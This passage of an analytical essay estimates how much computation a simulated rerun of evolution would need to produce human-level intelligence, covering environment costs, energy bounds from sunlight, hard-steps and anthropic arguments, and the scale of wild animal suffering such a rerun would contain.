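Cotra had assumed in her report that running a model would take far more computation than running its training environment. She thought this likely, though not certain, even for a rich simulated world. Her evidence was that programs that play video games use roughly as much computation as the games themselves. One commenter replied that the assumption suits networks trained on text or simple games better than it suits the evolution anchor. Sempere also passed on a scale from Misha Yagudin, who reviewed his post: an environment that adds 10 percent to the total is within the model's precision, one that multiplies it by ten makes the estimate a mistake, and one that multiplies it by 10^10 makes it a disaster. On that scale, adding crude worm bodies makes Cotra's estimate a mistake.

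Jennifer Lin had made a related criticism in April 2022, in *A review of the Bio-Anchors report*. As Ahuja and Schmidt summarise it, a rerun needs a complex environment, simulated bodies with senses and muscles that connect brains to it, and a range of possible brain designs comparable to the one evolution searched. Lin thought the environment might take a significant share of the total computation but gave no figure. She did not expect it to delay progress, given how good virtual reality already was.

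She was more worried about the range of designs. Brains contain elaborate feedback loops and change their own wiring during life, and nobody knows how to specify all the forms they could take. If programmers make the range too narrow, it will exclude the right design, and more computation won't fix that.

The largest estimate comes from the blogger Meandering Moose, who argued in *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* that the calculation shouldn't treat neurons as special. Evolution changes DNA, and whether an animal's DNA spreads depends on its heart, gut and surroundings as well as its brain. The post therefore estimates the computation needed to simulate everything at the level of molecules. It multiplies 10^28 atoms per person by 10^10 people, then by a million to allow for other life and the environment, and assumes one calculation per atom per second. Over 10^16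 seconds, that comes to 10^60 FLOP. The post gives 10^70, which Ahuja and Schmidt correct as a probable typing error.

Ahuja and Schmidt list this as a molecular simulation of the whole Earth, but it covers only 10^44 atoms, and the Earth has about 10^50. The assumed rate of one calculation per atom per second is also far too low, as the post says. Molecular simulations usually advance in steps of about 10^-15 seconds, so even one operation per atom per step would raise the total to 10^75 FLOP.

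| What the computer simulates | FLOP/s | FLOP over 10^16 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One Minecraft world | 5 × 10^11 | 5 × 10^27 |
| The atmosphere, on Sempere's weather computer | 6 × 10^16 | 6 × 10^32 |
| The Earth's surface, with a graphics card per 100 square metres | 5 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^40 |
| A crude body for each of 10^21 worms | 10^26 | 10^42 |
| A graphics card for each of 10^21 worms | 10^32 | 10^48 |
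| 10^44 atoms, at one calculation per second each | 10^44 | 10^60 |

Selection acts on whole animals, as Meandering Moose says, but that doesn't mean a computer must simulate them molecule by molecule. A hare's heart affects its chances of survival mainly through how fast and how far the hare can run, and a program could represent that with two numbers. It is hard to know which details can safely be simplified this way. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to describe the least detailed world that could produce human-level intelligence, and gave up. They considered including only what human senses can detect, but that would leave out microorganisms, which strongly influenced human evolution. A smaller planet would take less computation to simulate, but it would also hold fewer animals and so produce fewer mutations.

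### How realistic the world must be

Shulman and Bostrom preferred an artificial environment and pointed out that AI programs in 2012 already developed in very abstract settings, such as symbolic worlds for proving theorems and tournaments of simple games. They thought a well-designed test could plausibly measure an organism's competence with far fewer operations than it would take to simulate its brain for a lifetime.

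They also listed reasons why nature is inefficient at producing intelligence. A larger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, so a more intelligent animal may leave fewer offspring than a less intelligent one. Where most animals die young, they have little time to benefit from an ability to learn. Much of natural selection also comes from competition unrelated to intelligence, such as that between parasites and immune systems. A designer could avoid all this by setting a series of gradually harder problems.

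Shulman and Bostrom considered a sceptic who insists that general intelligence evolves only in something close to our ancestors' world. Evolution took place in a physical world that already existed, but a programmer would have to compute one. If the sceptic demanded accuracy down to the smallest particles, this would take a hopelessly large amount of computation. Putting the simulated brains into robots would avoid computing the physics, but the robots couldn't run faster than the real world. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that repeating important evolutionary developments this way might take millions of years.

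Language models provide the best evidence that an abstract environment can be enough. They have become capable across a wide range of subjects by training mainly on text, which takes almost no computation to supply. Ahuja and Schmidt cite Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, about as much as Cotra's worms perform in two seconds. But people wrote that text, and they had evolved in a physical world full of other animals. The success of language models supports the argument from problem difficulty by showing that engineers can produce broad competence without simulating a habitat, but it doesn't show that evolution could do the same starting from a few simulated neurons and a set of puzzles.

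Experiments with simulated evolution give the sceptic some support. Stanford HAI's *How Bodies Get Smarts* describes a study that began with 576 simulated creatures, each a sphere with jointed limbs. All started with the same kind of neural network and differed only in their bodies. Each creature learned to cross either flat ground or a landscape of ridges, steps and hills, then competed against three others for the chance to produce a mutated offspring. Bodies that evolved in the harder landscapes were better at learning new tasks. Richer surroundings did help, but a few hills and steps take very little computation to simulate.

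Artificial worlds have also tended to stop producing anything new. Bornhofen and Lattaud (2006) surveyed models in which creatures grow from simulated genes and wrote that every one seemed to reach a limit that prevented "long-lasting creative evolution". The survey is twenty years old, and the limit might have come from the small computers of the time or the way the genes built the bodies. Still, the survey suggests that people who simplify a simulated world can unknowingly remove something evolution needs.

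Shulman and Bostrom have the stronger case about intelligence in general, because engineers have already made so much progress without simulating a realistic world. But their argument doesn't apply to a faithful rerun, in which animals must live and die much as real ones did.

### Other animals as surroundings

Other animals are the most important part of most animals' surroundings. A hare has to find grass and shelter, but it also has to escape foxes, put up with ticks and compete with other hares. Foxes, unlike hills, evolve in response to hares. When hares get faster, foxes that can't catch them leave fewer cubs, so later foxes are faster too. This keeps the problem hard for both species without a designer having to keep inventing new tests.

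A programmer could replace the foxes with a simple rule, such as "run towards the nearest hare", but hares would soon evolve to exploit it. To remain a challenge, the foxes must also learn and evolve, so they need nervous systems, as well as prey, parasites and rivals that keep up with them. A richer world therefore tends to contain more simulated animals, and more that can suffer if they are sentient.

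AlphaGo's successor, for example, learned by playing against itself, so its environment consisted of a board, a few rules and an opponent as good as it was. Nearly all the computation in that environment went into the opponent. Cotra pointed out that when several intelligent agents have to interact, they can all be copies of one model. Programmers then don't have to design each one separately, but the computer still has to run every copy.

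Sempere's objection is weaker against the existing totals. Those from Cotra and from Shulman and Bostrom already include the brains in the environment, because they count every branch of the animal kingdom. They leave out bodies, terrain, plants and microbes. One commenter on Sempere's post added that a count of neurons also misses the difficult problems that simple organisms solve without any neurons, for instance through their immune systems.

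The objection is much stronger against a rerun of the human line alone, because the programmers would have to replace the missing animals with something that made life difficult in the same useful ways.

### An estimate from sunlight

Life runs almost entirely on sunlight, and computation takes energy, so the sunlight that reached the Earth limits how much computation living things could have done. The energy method uses this limit, so it doesn't require counting animals. Ege Erdil made the first estimate of this kind, using a law of physics called Landauer's limit.

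Landauer's limit is the least energy needed to erase one bit (a 0 or 1). Erasure reduces the bit's possible states from two to one, which lowers its entropy. By the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much, so the erasure releases heat. The minimum heat is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.4 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.69. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, that is 3 × 10^-21 joules. A computer that never erased anything could in principle avoid this limit, but ordinary computers erase bits constantly.

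According to *Thermodynamic Bound on Energy and Negentropy Costs of Inference* (2025), current chips use about 10^-11 joules for an arithmetic step on 32-bit numbers, a hundred million times the minimum of about 10^-19 joules given by a simple application of the limit.

Ahuja and Schmidt set out Erdil's calculation:

1. The Earth has an energy budget of about 4 × 10^24 joules a year, close to the amount of sunlight it absorbs.
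2. At 3 K, about the temperature of deep space, erasing a bit takes at least 3 × 10^-23 joules, so this energy could pay for 10^47 erasures a year.
3. The Earth's surface is at about 300 K, which makes each erasure a hundred times more expensive and leaves 10^45.
4. Each FLOP probably took evolution 100 to 1,000 erasures.
5. Real physical systems use 10,000 to 100,000 times the minimum energy.
6. Only a hundredth to a thousandth of the energy went into evolution.

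Together these steps leave between 10^34 and 10^37 FLOP a year. Erdil took 10^36, which over a billion years gives 10^45 FLOP. The ends of his ranges would give 10^43 to 10^46.

Ahuja and Schmidt thought the brain would be a better guide than a theoretical minimum. They assumed that a human brain does more computation per joule than sunlight produced on average, since most sunlight only warms the ground, sea and air. *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, their spreadsheet, divides the total energy by the energy a brain uses per FLOP. A second version uses the energy of the whole body, because a brain cannot work without one. They report upper bounds of 6 × 10^40 FLOP for the brain and 2 × 10^40 for the body, both slightly below Cotra's 10^41.

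These results do not follow from the method as described. A human brain uses about 20 watts, so at 10^15 FLOP/s it spends 2 × 10^-14 joules per FLOP. Erdil's energy budget over a billion years is 4 × 10^33 joules, which at that rate is enough for 2 × 10^47 FLOP. For the body, Macmillan's *Energy needs and expenditures can be measured* converts the average man's 1,700 Calories a day to 82 watts. Using 82 watts in place of the brain's 20 gives 5 × 10^46 FLOP. Both published figures are too low by a factor of about three million, so the cause must be something the two calculations share, either a mistake or a large discount that the description leaves out.

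The corrected figures agree well with Erdil's. His allowances for erasures and inefficiency imply between 3 × 10^-15 and 3 × 10^-13 joules per FLOP, and the brain's 2 × 10^-14 is near the middle of that range. If only a thousandth to a hundredth of the sunlight went into evolution, as he assumed, the brain method gives 2 × 10^44 to 2 × 10^45 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt's main conclusion, that the energy method lowers the upper bound to 2 × 10^40 FLOP, is therefore wrong.

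Food sets a tighter limit. Plants and algae store roughly a thousandth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, and animals live on that stored energy. If all of it had powered brains as efficient as ours for a billion years, those brains would have done about 2 × 10^44 FLOP. Cotra's estimate is well below this limit. Her 10^25 FLOP/s would take 2 × 10^11 watts at the efficiency of a human brain, about 1/600 of the rate at which plants and algae store energy today.

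### What the energy bound leaves open

The bound is proportional to the estimate used for the brain's computation, and Ahuja and Schmidt note that the estimates in Carlsmith's study run from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. The bound also depends on what counts as computation. The Santa Fe Institute says that the biosphere as a whole computes orders of magnitude more efficiently than supercomputers, but it counts the chemistry inside every cell as well as the activity of neurons.

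Even a perfect bound would apply only to the computation that living things did, and a computer may need far more than that to imitate them. Simulating Cotra's worms with Hodgkin-Huxley neurons would take 4 × 10^45 FLOP, which is above the limit from food, even though real worms lived on the food available. The simulation can exceed the limit because a computer has to calculate the electrical currents that simply flow in a real neuron. Ahuja and Schmidt acknowledge this gap and add that the bound probably leaves out the computation needed to simulate the environment.

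At 10^-19 joules per FLOP, the molecular simulation's 10^60 FLOP would take 10^41 joules, about 25 million times the energy of the sunlight that the Earth absorbed in a billion years of real evolution. Cotra's 10^41 FLOP would take only 10^22 joules at the same efficiency, about as much as the Earth absorbs from sunlight in one day. On current chips, Cotra's computation would take as much energy as the Earth absorbs in 250,000 years.

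## How many attempts it might take

All the estimates so far cover a single attempt. Cotra's 10^41 FLOP estimate covers the neural computation in the history of Earth, where human intelligence did evolve. If it evolves on most planets with life, one rerun would probably be enough. If it evolves on one in a million, programmers who reproduced Earth's conditions but not its lucky events would need about a million reruns on average.

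Shulman and Bostrom describe two extreme possibilities. Under Non-hard Intelligence, which both arguments from evolution assume, most planets with life produce human-level intelligence. Under Hard Intelligence, workable designs are so rare that only one in 10^1000 planets with life does. In both cases, anyone who investigates their own origins will find that evolution produced intelligence, because planets where it failed to do so have no investigators. This bias in the evidence is called an observation selection effect.

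The effect doesn't apply to everything that evolved. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman compares intelligence with sonar. People could have existed on a planet without bats or dolphins, so finding sonar on Earth is evidence that it isn't absurdly hard to evolve. Finding intelligence here isn't the same kind of evidence, because people could only have found themselves on a planet where it had evolved.

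### God's Coin Toss

Philosophers disagree about how much people can learn from the fact that they exist. Shulman and Bostrom compare the two main positions with a thought experiment called God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person wakes alone in a numbered room and knows how the experiment works. Your room number is ten or lower. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

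Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), observers should reason as if they were randomly selected from their reference class, the group of observers they count themselves among. Suppose the class includes everyone God created. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. After heads, everyone has a number from one to ten, but after tails only one person in a hundred does. Learning that your number is ten or lower therefore makes heads a hundred times as likely as tails.

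The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Tails creates a hundred times as many people as heads, so under SIA you should think tails a hundred times as likely before you see the number. Seeing a low number then favors heads by the same factor, so the two effects cancel.

| | Probability of heads before seeing the number | Probability of heads after seeing a low number |
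|---|---|---|
| SSA alone | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SSA with SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), if the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, all of them live on planets where intelligence evolved, whether that is hard or easy, so your existence isn't evidence for either. The self-indication assumption (SIA) instead multiplies the odds of Non-hard Intelligence by 10^1000, because there would be that many times more observers like us if it were true. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if other evidence made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times as probable, a believer in SIA should still happily bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it is false.

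Many people take that bet as a reason to distrust SIA. SIA would also make you certain that the universe contains infinitely many people like you, provided you had given the idea any chance at all. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, proposed replacing both assumptions with the rule that observers should take account of everything they remember. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, object that Neal's rule also favours universes with more observers. They multiply the chance that a particular observer exists, which rises with the number of observers, by the chance of picking her, which falls in proportion, so the number cancels out. Under their rule, life could still be very rare even though it appeared early on Earth.

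Even under the self-indication assumption (SIA), the first attempt might fail. SIA favours hypotheses on which many observers have our evidence, including that we evolved late on an old planet and see no aliens. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA is compatible with intelligence being some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system. Anyone who rejects SIA has to look for evidence in the details of evolutionary history.

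### Clever animals outside the human line

The selection effect guarantees only that intelligence and everything it required evolved once, in our own lineage, so clever animals in other lineages are evidence about how easily intelligence evolves. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very simple nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large brains, good memories, visual communication and tool use. The ancestors of crows and ravens separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, which separated from our line about 100 million years ago, also use tools and can recognise themselves in a mirror.

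Convergent evolution is the independent appearance of similar traits in separate lineages. Shulman and Bostrom show how to weigh it as evidence using the self-sampling assumption (SSA). If you start out thinking it equally likely that echolocation exists on 1 percent or on 100 percent of planets with observers, finding it on Earth makes 100 percent a hundred times as likely as 1 percent. By the same reasoning, the separate evolution of intelligence in octopuses and crows is evidence that evolution can get from a simple worm to a fairly clever animal without extraordinary luck.

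But these animals may be clever in a way that doesn't lead to general intelligence. Chess programs beat every human player, and nobody can make one generally intelligent by improving its chess. Octopus brains might have a similar limit.

The shared ancestor, a worm, may also have had some obscure and improbable feature that made large brains possible in all its descendants. Similarly, eyes evolved separately in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. Shulman and Bostrom add that nervous systems evolved only once, so neurons might have been extremely improbable. Zoologists now dispute the single origin. In 2014 Leonid Moroz and colleagues argued from the genome of a comb jelly, a transparent marine animal, that its ancestors had evolved neurons independently. If they were right, neurons are probably not a great obstacle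 to evolving intelligence.

No other living animal has reached human-level intelligence, perhaps because the final stage of its evolution is improbable. The first species to reach it may also prevent others from doing so, since humans have taken over the niche of the dominant tool-user and every other hominid of comparable ability is extinct. Shulman is left with three possibilities: human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from a flatworm-like ancestor, it may require great luck even after animals as clever as crows exist, or the ancestor may have had an unusually extensible kind of brain.

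### What the timing shows

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that the timing of our own evolution is another clue to how many attempts intelligence might take. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the brightening Sun will probably make it uninhabitable for complex life in roughly another billion. The time evolution typically needs to produce intelligence has no obvious connection to a star's lifetime, so it would be a coincidence if the two were similar. If evolution typically needed much less time, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. Carter concluded that it typically needs much more, and that most planets become uninhabitable before intelligence evolves. On the few where it evolves in time, it tends to evolve late.

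Carter's model became known as the hard-steps model. A hard step is a necessary evolutionary change whose average waiting time is longer than the planet's habitable period. The steps must occur in order, and each has a constant chance per year of happening once the previous one has. The chance of completing *n* steps within a time *t* is then roughly proportional to *t^n*, as long as that chance is small. On the rare planets that complete them all, the steps tend to be evenly spaced, and the last one occurs on average *n*/(*n* + 1) of the way through the habitable period. Humans arrived about 4.5 billion years into Earth's habitable period of 5.5 billion years, or 82 percent of the way through, which fits four or five steps.

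A much larger number of hard steps fits Earth's timing poorly. The economist Robin Hanson calculated that with seven hard steps, only 21 percent (0.8⁷) of successful planets would have finished as early as Earth did.

The model can estimate how many hard steps there were, but not how hard they were. Hanson's example is a person who must open five locks by trial and error. On average the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours, but the person has only one hour, and we hear only about successes. In one success, the three hardest locks took 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. Shulman and Bostrom add that a lock that takes a million years on average would show similar times among the successes, because everyone who took longer than an hour is excluded from the sample.

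In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) tried to estimate how hard it is for intelligent life to evolve. They considered four transitions: the origin of life, cells with nuclei (eukaryotes), sexual reproduction, and human intelligence. They initially assumed that the average waiting time for each could be anywhere from a few minutes to 10^19 years, with every order of magnitude equally likely. They then updated these probabilities using dates from the fossil record, correcting for the fact that only planets where all four transitions occurred have observers to study that record.

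After the update, the four-step version gave an 89 percent probability that fewer than one in 10^24 Earth-like planets would produce intelligence. The observable universe has roughly 10^24 stars. The late dates rule out very short waiting times, but because of the selection effect they can't rule out very long ones.

Much of this result comes from the starting assumptions. Before the researchers used any fossils, their model already gave a 29 percent probability to odds below one in 10^24. To give even a 10 percent probability to intelligence having better than one-in-ten odds, they would have had to assume that no transition takes more than about 16 billion years on average. They call such a limit unrealistically strict, but the fossils can't rule it out. A second, independent origin of one of the transitions would be much better evidence, because it would show that the transition isn't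 extremely improbable. Multicellular life, for example, seems to have arisen more than 40 times.

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there were no hard steps. They examine five common candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, eukaryotes, multicellular animals, and humans. Each seems to have happened only once, but it need not have been improbable. Earlier or rival versions may have died out without leaving recognisable fossils. The first success may also have occupied the niche or changed the environment so that nothing similar could evolve again. For instance, early life eventually added oxygen to the atmosphere, which destroyed the chemical conditions in which life had begun.

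One possible explanation for humans' late arrival is that the planet changed slowly. People need at least half of today's oxygen level, which the atmosphere reached reliably only about 400 million years ago, so humans could not have lived here for the first 91 percent of Earth's history, however quickly evolution worked. If this is right, programmers could skip much of the wait by giving the simulated planet a modern atmosphere from the start.

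Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested a version in which the last transitions had to wait for oxygen. That version made fast transitions more likely, but it still gave a probability of more than 60 percent that the odds were below one in 10^12, because a transition that happened quickly once could still take a long time on average.

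Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, keeps the hard steps but adds the planetary delays. He argues that oxygen-producing photosynthesis took about half a billion years to transform the atmosphere, and that more than a billion years passed between the first eukaryotes and the rise of animals. With 1.5 billion years of delay removed, intelligence arrives 3 billion years into a 4-billion-year period, which fits three hard steps. Watson himself estimates two or three, and both of his main candidates came before animals.

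The timing therefore doesn't give us a usable probability. The fossil dates are consistent with almost no Earth-like planets producing intelligence and, if Mills and colleagues are right about oxygen, with most of them producing it. There is better evidence about where the improbable steps might be, which matters because a rerun that starts with neurons needs to repeat only the steps that came later.

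### From probability to computation

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the average number of attempts needed is 1/*p*. When *p* is small, there is about a 37 percent chance that all of those attempts fail, and a 95 percent chance of at least one success takes about 3/*p* attempts. Multiplying Cotra's figure by 1/*p* gives 10^47 FLOP if one attempt in a million succeeds, and 10^65 if one in 10^24 does. Under Hard Intelligence, the total is 10^1041 FLOP, which no conceivable computer could perform.

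Restarting is a wasteful way to get past several hard steps, though, because each new attempt loses the progress of the last. In a forum discussion, *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Erdil, who estimated evolution's computation from sunlight, considered the better method of letting one world run longer. A simulated sun doesn't have to brighten, so programmers can keep that world running far longer than Earth will last. With ten hard steps, doubling the time multiplies the chance of success by 2^10, or about a thousand.

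To estimate the chance of success, Erdil used Hanson's model of alien civilisations that expand through space, in which these civilisations start about a billion light years apart. He assumed that a cube a billion light years on each side contains 10^20 planets, which suggests that about one planet in 10^20 produces such a civilisation within ten billion years. Raising that chance to roughly even odds requires a run about 10^(20/*n*) times as long, where *n* is the number of hard steps.

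| Hard steps | How many times longer the run must be | Total FLOP, starting from Cotra's 10^41 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^20 | 10^61 |
| 2 | 10^10 | 10^51 |
| 3 | 5 × 10^6 | 5 × 10^47 |
| 6 | 2,000 | 2 × 10^44 |
| 10 | 100 | 10^43 |

Ahuja and Schmidt report Erdil's correction as up to six orders of magnitude, which raises the estimate from 10^41 to as much as 10^47 FLOP. They don't show how they got six, but they give a range of three to twelve hard steps for Hanson's model, and three steps would require a correction of between six and seven orders of magnitude. If there were only two hard steps, as Watson thinks possible, the correction would be larger still, at ten orders of magnitude.

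The formula also works well only if the steps are about equally hard. If there are two steps and one accounts for nearly all of the improbability, the run would have to be nearly 10^20 times as long, instead of 10^10. We can't tell from the dates of the steps which case is ours, for the same reason that we couldn't tell from the opening times which lock was hardest.

On the other hand, the one-in-10^20 chance covers everything from a lifeless planet to a civilisation spreading between the stars. A rerun that starts with neurons has to repeat only the steps that came after them, which could account for very little of that improbability.

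Erdil also suggests that the correction might be zero. Apes became humans within about ten million years, whereas hard steps should typically be hundreds of millions of years apart. He argues that if the abilities that matter for general intelligence evolved during that short period, they can't have required a hard step. Shulman and Bostrom draw a weaker conclusion from the same model, that at most one hard step has occurred since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

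The difference depends on when the last step became possible. If only an ape could have taken it, it took ten million years, which is shorter than we would expect for a hard step. But if any sufficiently clever animal could have evolved something like language, the step may have been possible for a hundred million years or more before it happened, so it could be both recent and very improbable. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) treats the genetic code and symbolic language as the two main bottlenecks. Carter's first list was a similar pair, the genetic code and a final breakthrough in the brain.

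### What the failed attempts would contain

The number of attempts affects both computation and suffering, but how much depends on where the attempts fail. Suppose programmers simulate whole planets from the beginning, and most get stuck at one improbable step.

| Where most attempts get stuck | What lives in a failed attempt |
|---|---|
| Origin of life | Nothing |
| Oxygen-producing photosynthesis, eukaryotes or sex | Microbes |
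| Multicellular animals | Microbes, and perhaps plants and fungi |
| A nervous system that can grow into a large brain | Animals with simple nervous systems |
| Human-level intelligence | A full animal history, possibly including animals as clever as crows and octopuses |

A million failed runs would contain no animals that could suffer if the improbable step came before nervous systems, but about a million times as many animals as Earth's history did if it was the last step. Running a single world a million times longer would not avoid the suffering in the second case, since its animals would keep living and dying throughout.

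Most of the proposed hard steps came before animals. Intelligence evolved separately in octopuses, crows and elephants, which makes an improbable step between simple worms and clever animals less likely. A rerun that starts with neurons could still take many attempts if the ancestral worm had some rare feature that later brains depended on, or if the final step to human intelligence was improbable.

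Programmers could try to avoid the first problem by starting with a copy of the worm-like ancestor we share with octopuses. The copy would include any lucky features the original had evolved. But that animal is extinct, and the worms alive today have been evolving for as long as we have, so none of them is a reliable substitute. If the programmers unknowingly left out the feature that intelligence depended on, every attempt could simulate hundreds of millions of years of animal life without reaching human-level intelligence.

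Starting later would reduce the number of animals much further. The human line separated from the chimpanzee line about 6 million years ago, so a rerun that began there would cover only about 1 percent of the time covered by a rerun that began with the worm. But the programmers would first need a working simulation of an ape's brain, which is already most of what the rerun was supposed to produce.

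Stopping failed attempts early would help only if the programmers could recognise failure. Under the hard-steps model they can't, because a world that has gone 300 million years without the next step is as likely to reach it in the coming year as a world that has just completed the previous one. Suppose a step takes 100 billion years on average. Running one world for that long would produce the same average number of successes, and the same amount of animal life, as running a thousand saved copies of it for 100 million years each. Saving a world after each hard step avoids repeating the earlier history, but it doesn't shorten the wait for the next step.

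Evolution could also reach a dead end, and stopping those attempts early would greatly reduce the amount of animal life simulated. Shulman and Bostrom imagine an early nervous system that can't develop into a human-level brain but spreads so widely that no better design can replace it. If 999 attempts in a thousand ended this way, and the programmers could detect this and stop each one a tenth of the way through, the thousand attempts would contain about as much animal life as 101 full histories. But the programmers would need a reliable sign of a dead end. Slow progress isn't reliable, because a limit of 500 million years from the first neurons would have ended Earth's evolution in the age of the dinosaurs, long before humans appeared.

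## What natural selection does to the animals it acts on

Most animals die before they are old enough to breed, and a faithful rerun of evolution would reproduce those deaths. If a population stays about the same size over many generations, each pair of parents has on average only two offspring that survive to breed. Nearly all the rest die before they are old enough to, however many the parents produce.

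### The surplus of offspring

Suppose a female mammal bears ten young over her lifetime. Two of them replace her and her mate, and the other eight die early. If all ten survived and bred at the same rate, the population would grow fivefold each generation. After thirty generations a single pair would have about 2 × 10^21 living descendants, nearly twice the number of worms in Cotra's estimate. No planet could feed such a population for long, nor could any computer simulate it.

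In a stable population, a fish that lays a million eggs over her lifetime leaves an average of two offspring that survive to breed, and the other 999,998 die before they can. Each egg has one chance in 500,000 of becoming a parent, compared with one in five for the young of a mammal that bears ten. If four of the million survived instead of two, the fish population would double each generation and be about a million times larger after twenty.

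Many species are more like the fish than the mammal, a point the economist Yew-Kwang Ng popularised among people concerned with animal suffering. *Towards Welfare Biology* (Ng, 1995) reproduces a table of offspring per breeding season that lists 4 to 6 eggs for a starling, about 8,500 for an American lobster and two million for a common scallop. The ocean sunfish may lay 300 million eggs at a time, more than any other vertebrate, according to *The Problem of Evil in Nature* (Horta, 2015). The worm *C. elegans* usually fertilises its own eggs and lays about 300, of which only one needs to survive to replace the parent.

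Selection doesn't remove this waste, because it favours the parents with the most surviving offspring, regardless of how many others die. A starling that laid twelve eggs couldn't feed all the chicks and might raise fewer than a starling that laid five. A cod doesn't feed its young at all, so it does better to put its energy into more eggs. Biologists have traditionally called the starling's way of breeding K-selection and the cod's r-selection, although most species fall somewhere between the extremes. The letters come from Pierre-François Verhulst's equation for population growth:

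dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Here N is the number of animals alive, r is the rate at which they would multiply if nothing limited them, and K is the largest population the environment can support. Growth stops when N reaches K, whatever the value of r. A species that bred twice as fast would end up with the same number of adults and more dead young. Ng found that growth rates don't affect equilibrium numbers in a standard model of two competing species either. He concluded that lower birth rates could greatly improve animals' welfare without reducing their numbers. But selection won't bring this about by itself, because a variant that leaves fewer surviving offspring than its neighbours disappears.

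Horta attributes the surplus of young to scarcity and natural selection together, because on a finite planet the variants with more young spread until hunger, disease or predators stop them. This seems a better account than Wahlberg's (2024) in *Natural Selection, Scarcity and Evil*, which argues that selection is innocuous and that scarcity is the real source of the harm. Wahlberg is right that selection doesn't strictly need early death, since it could act on animals that all lived to old age and differed in how many young they had.

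Deaths make the next generation better adapted only when they depend on inherited differences, and many do not. Whether a fish larva drifts into a jellyfish, for example, depends mostly on luck.

### How wild animals die

Biologists can find out how wild animals die by fitting them with radio transmitters and then looking for the bodies. Hill, DeVault and Belant (2019), in *Cause‐specific mortality of the world's terrestrial vertebrates*, combined 1,114 such studies of 120,657 mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians. Biologists had identified the cause of 42,755 deaths. Predators caused 55 percent of these and legal hunting 17 percent, while starvation, disease and accidents each caused less than 10 percent. People directly caused 28 percent in total. Predators caused about three-quarters of the remaining deaths, which is a better guide to a rerun of evolution because the rerun would contain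 no people until the very end.

Being killed by a predator is usually the quickest of these deaths. A chase typically lasts a minute or two, and many predators then kill at once with a bite to the skull or neck, because struggling prey might escape. But African wild dogs and hyenas often start eating an animal while it is still alive. The philosopher Jeff McMahan writes that such deaths can take 15 minutes or more.

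A predator's attack may hurt less than it appears to. *Positive Wild Animal Welfare* (Browning and Veit, 2023) cites the explorer David Livingstone, who described being caught by a lion as "dreamy" and noticed his injuries only after he had escaped. It also cites experiments in which rats became less sensitive to pain after encountering a cat. A drug that blocks opioids reversed the effect, which suggests the rats' brains had released natural painkillers. But McMahan notes that people's reports vary widely, and some survivors remember extreme pain and terror.

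Starvation is slower. An animal without food uses up its stored sugar, then its fat, then its muscles, until its organs fail or something else kills it. How long this takes depends mostly on its size and reserves. A shrew can starve in less than a day, but a male emperor penguin fasts for about four months while he incubates an egg. Newly hatched fish live on their yolk and must start catching prey within days of finishing it. Browning and Veit write that deaths from starvation and illness take days or even weeks.

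The figure of less than 10 percent probably understates the effect of hunger. A hungry deer feeds in more dangerous places and runs less well, so a wolf may catch it before it starves, and the biologist who finds the body will record predation as the cause of death. The same is true of disease. The chytrid fungus, for example, infects the skin through which frogs absorb water and salts. Over weeks, the salts in an infected frog's blood can fall so low that its heart stops, but the frog may be too sluggish to avoid a snake long before then.

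Hill and colleagues have no separate category for parasites. Most parasites need their hosts alive, so they weaken them without killing them quickly. Parasitoid wasps do kill their hosts. The female lays her eggs in or on a caterpillar, and the larvae eat it from the inside, often leaving its vital organs until last, so it stays alive for a week or more. In an 1860 letter that Horta quotes, Charles Darwin wrote that he could not believe a good and all-powerful God had created these wasps "with the express intention of their feeding within the living bodies of Caterpillars".

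Parasites make up about 40 percent of known animal species, according to a frequently quoted estimate, and in 2008 Andrew Dobson and colleagues estimated that vertebrates alone have between 75,000 and 300,000 species of parasitic worm. But these species counts don't show how many animals parasites kill, and there is no figure for that comparable to the 55 percent for predators.

The figures for all these causes come from an unrepresentative group of animals. About 85 percent of the studies that Hill and colleagues collected took place in North America, and more than half tracked carnivores or hoofed mammals such as deer. A transmitter generally has to weigh less than 5 percent of the animal's weight, which excludes most small species. The collection contains no fish, invertebrates or young amphibians, and very few young reptiles. An earlier review of mammal deaths left out juveniles for lack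 of data, according to Wild Animal Initiative's *How wild animals die*. Among the mammals that Hill and colleagues covered, predators caused a larger share of deaths in the young than in adults.

Nearly all early deaths occur among animals like cod, whose day-old young cannot be fitted with transmitters. Biologists know that almost all of these young die, but have little idea how many starve and how many get eaten.

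### Does suffering outweigh enjoyment?

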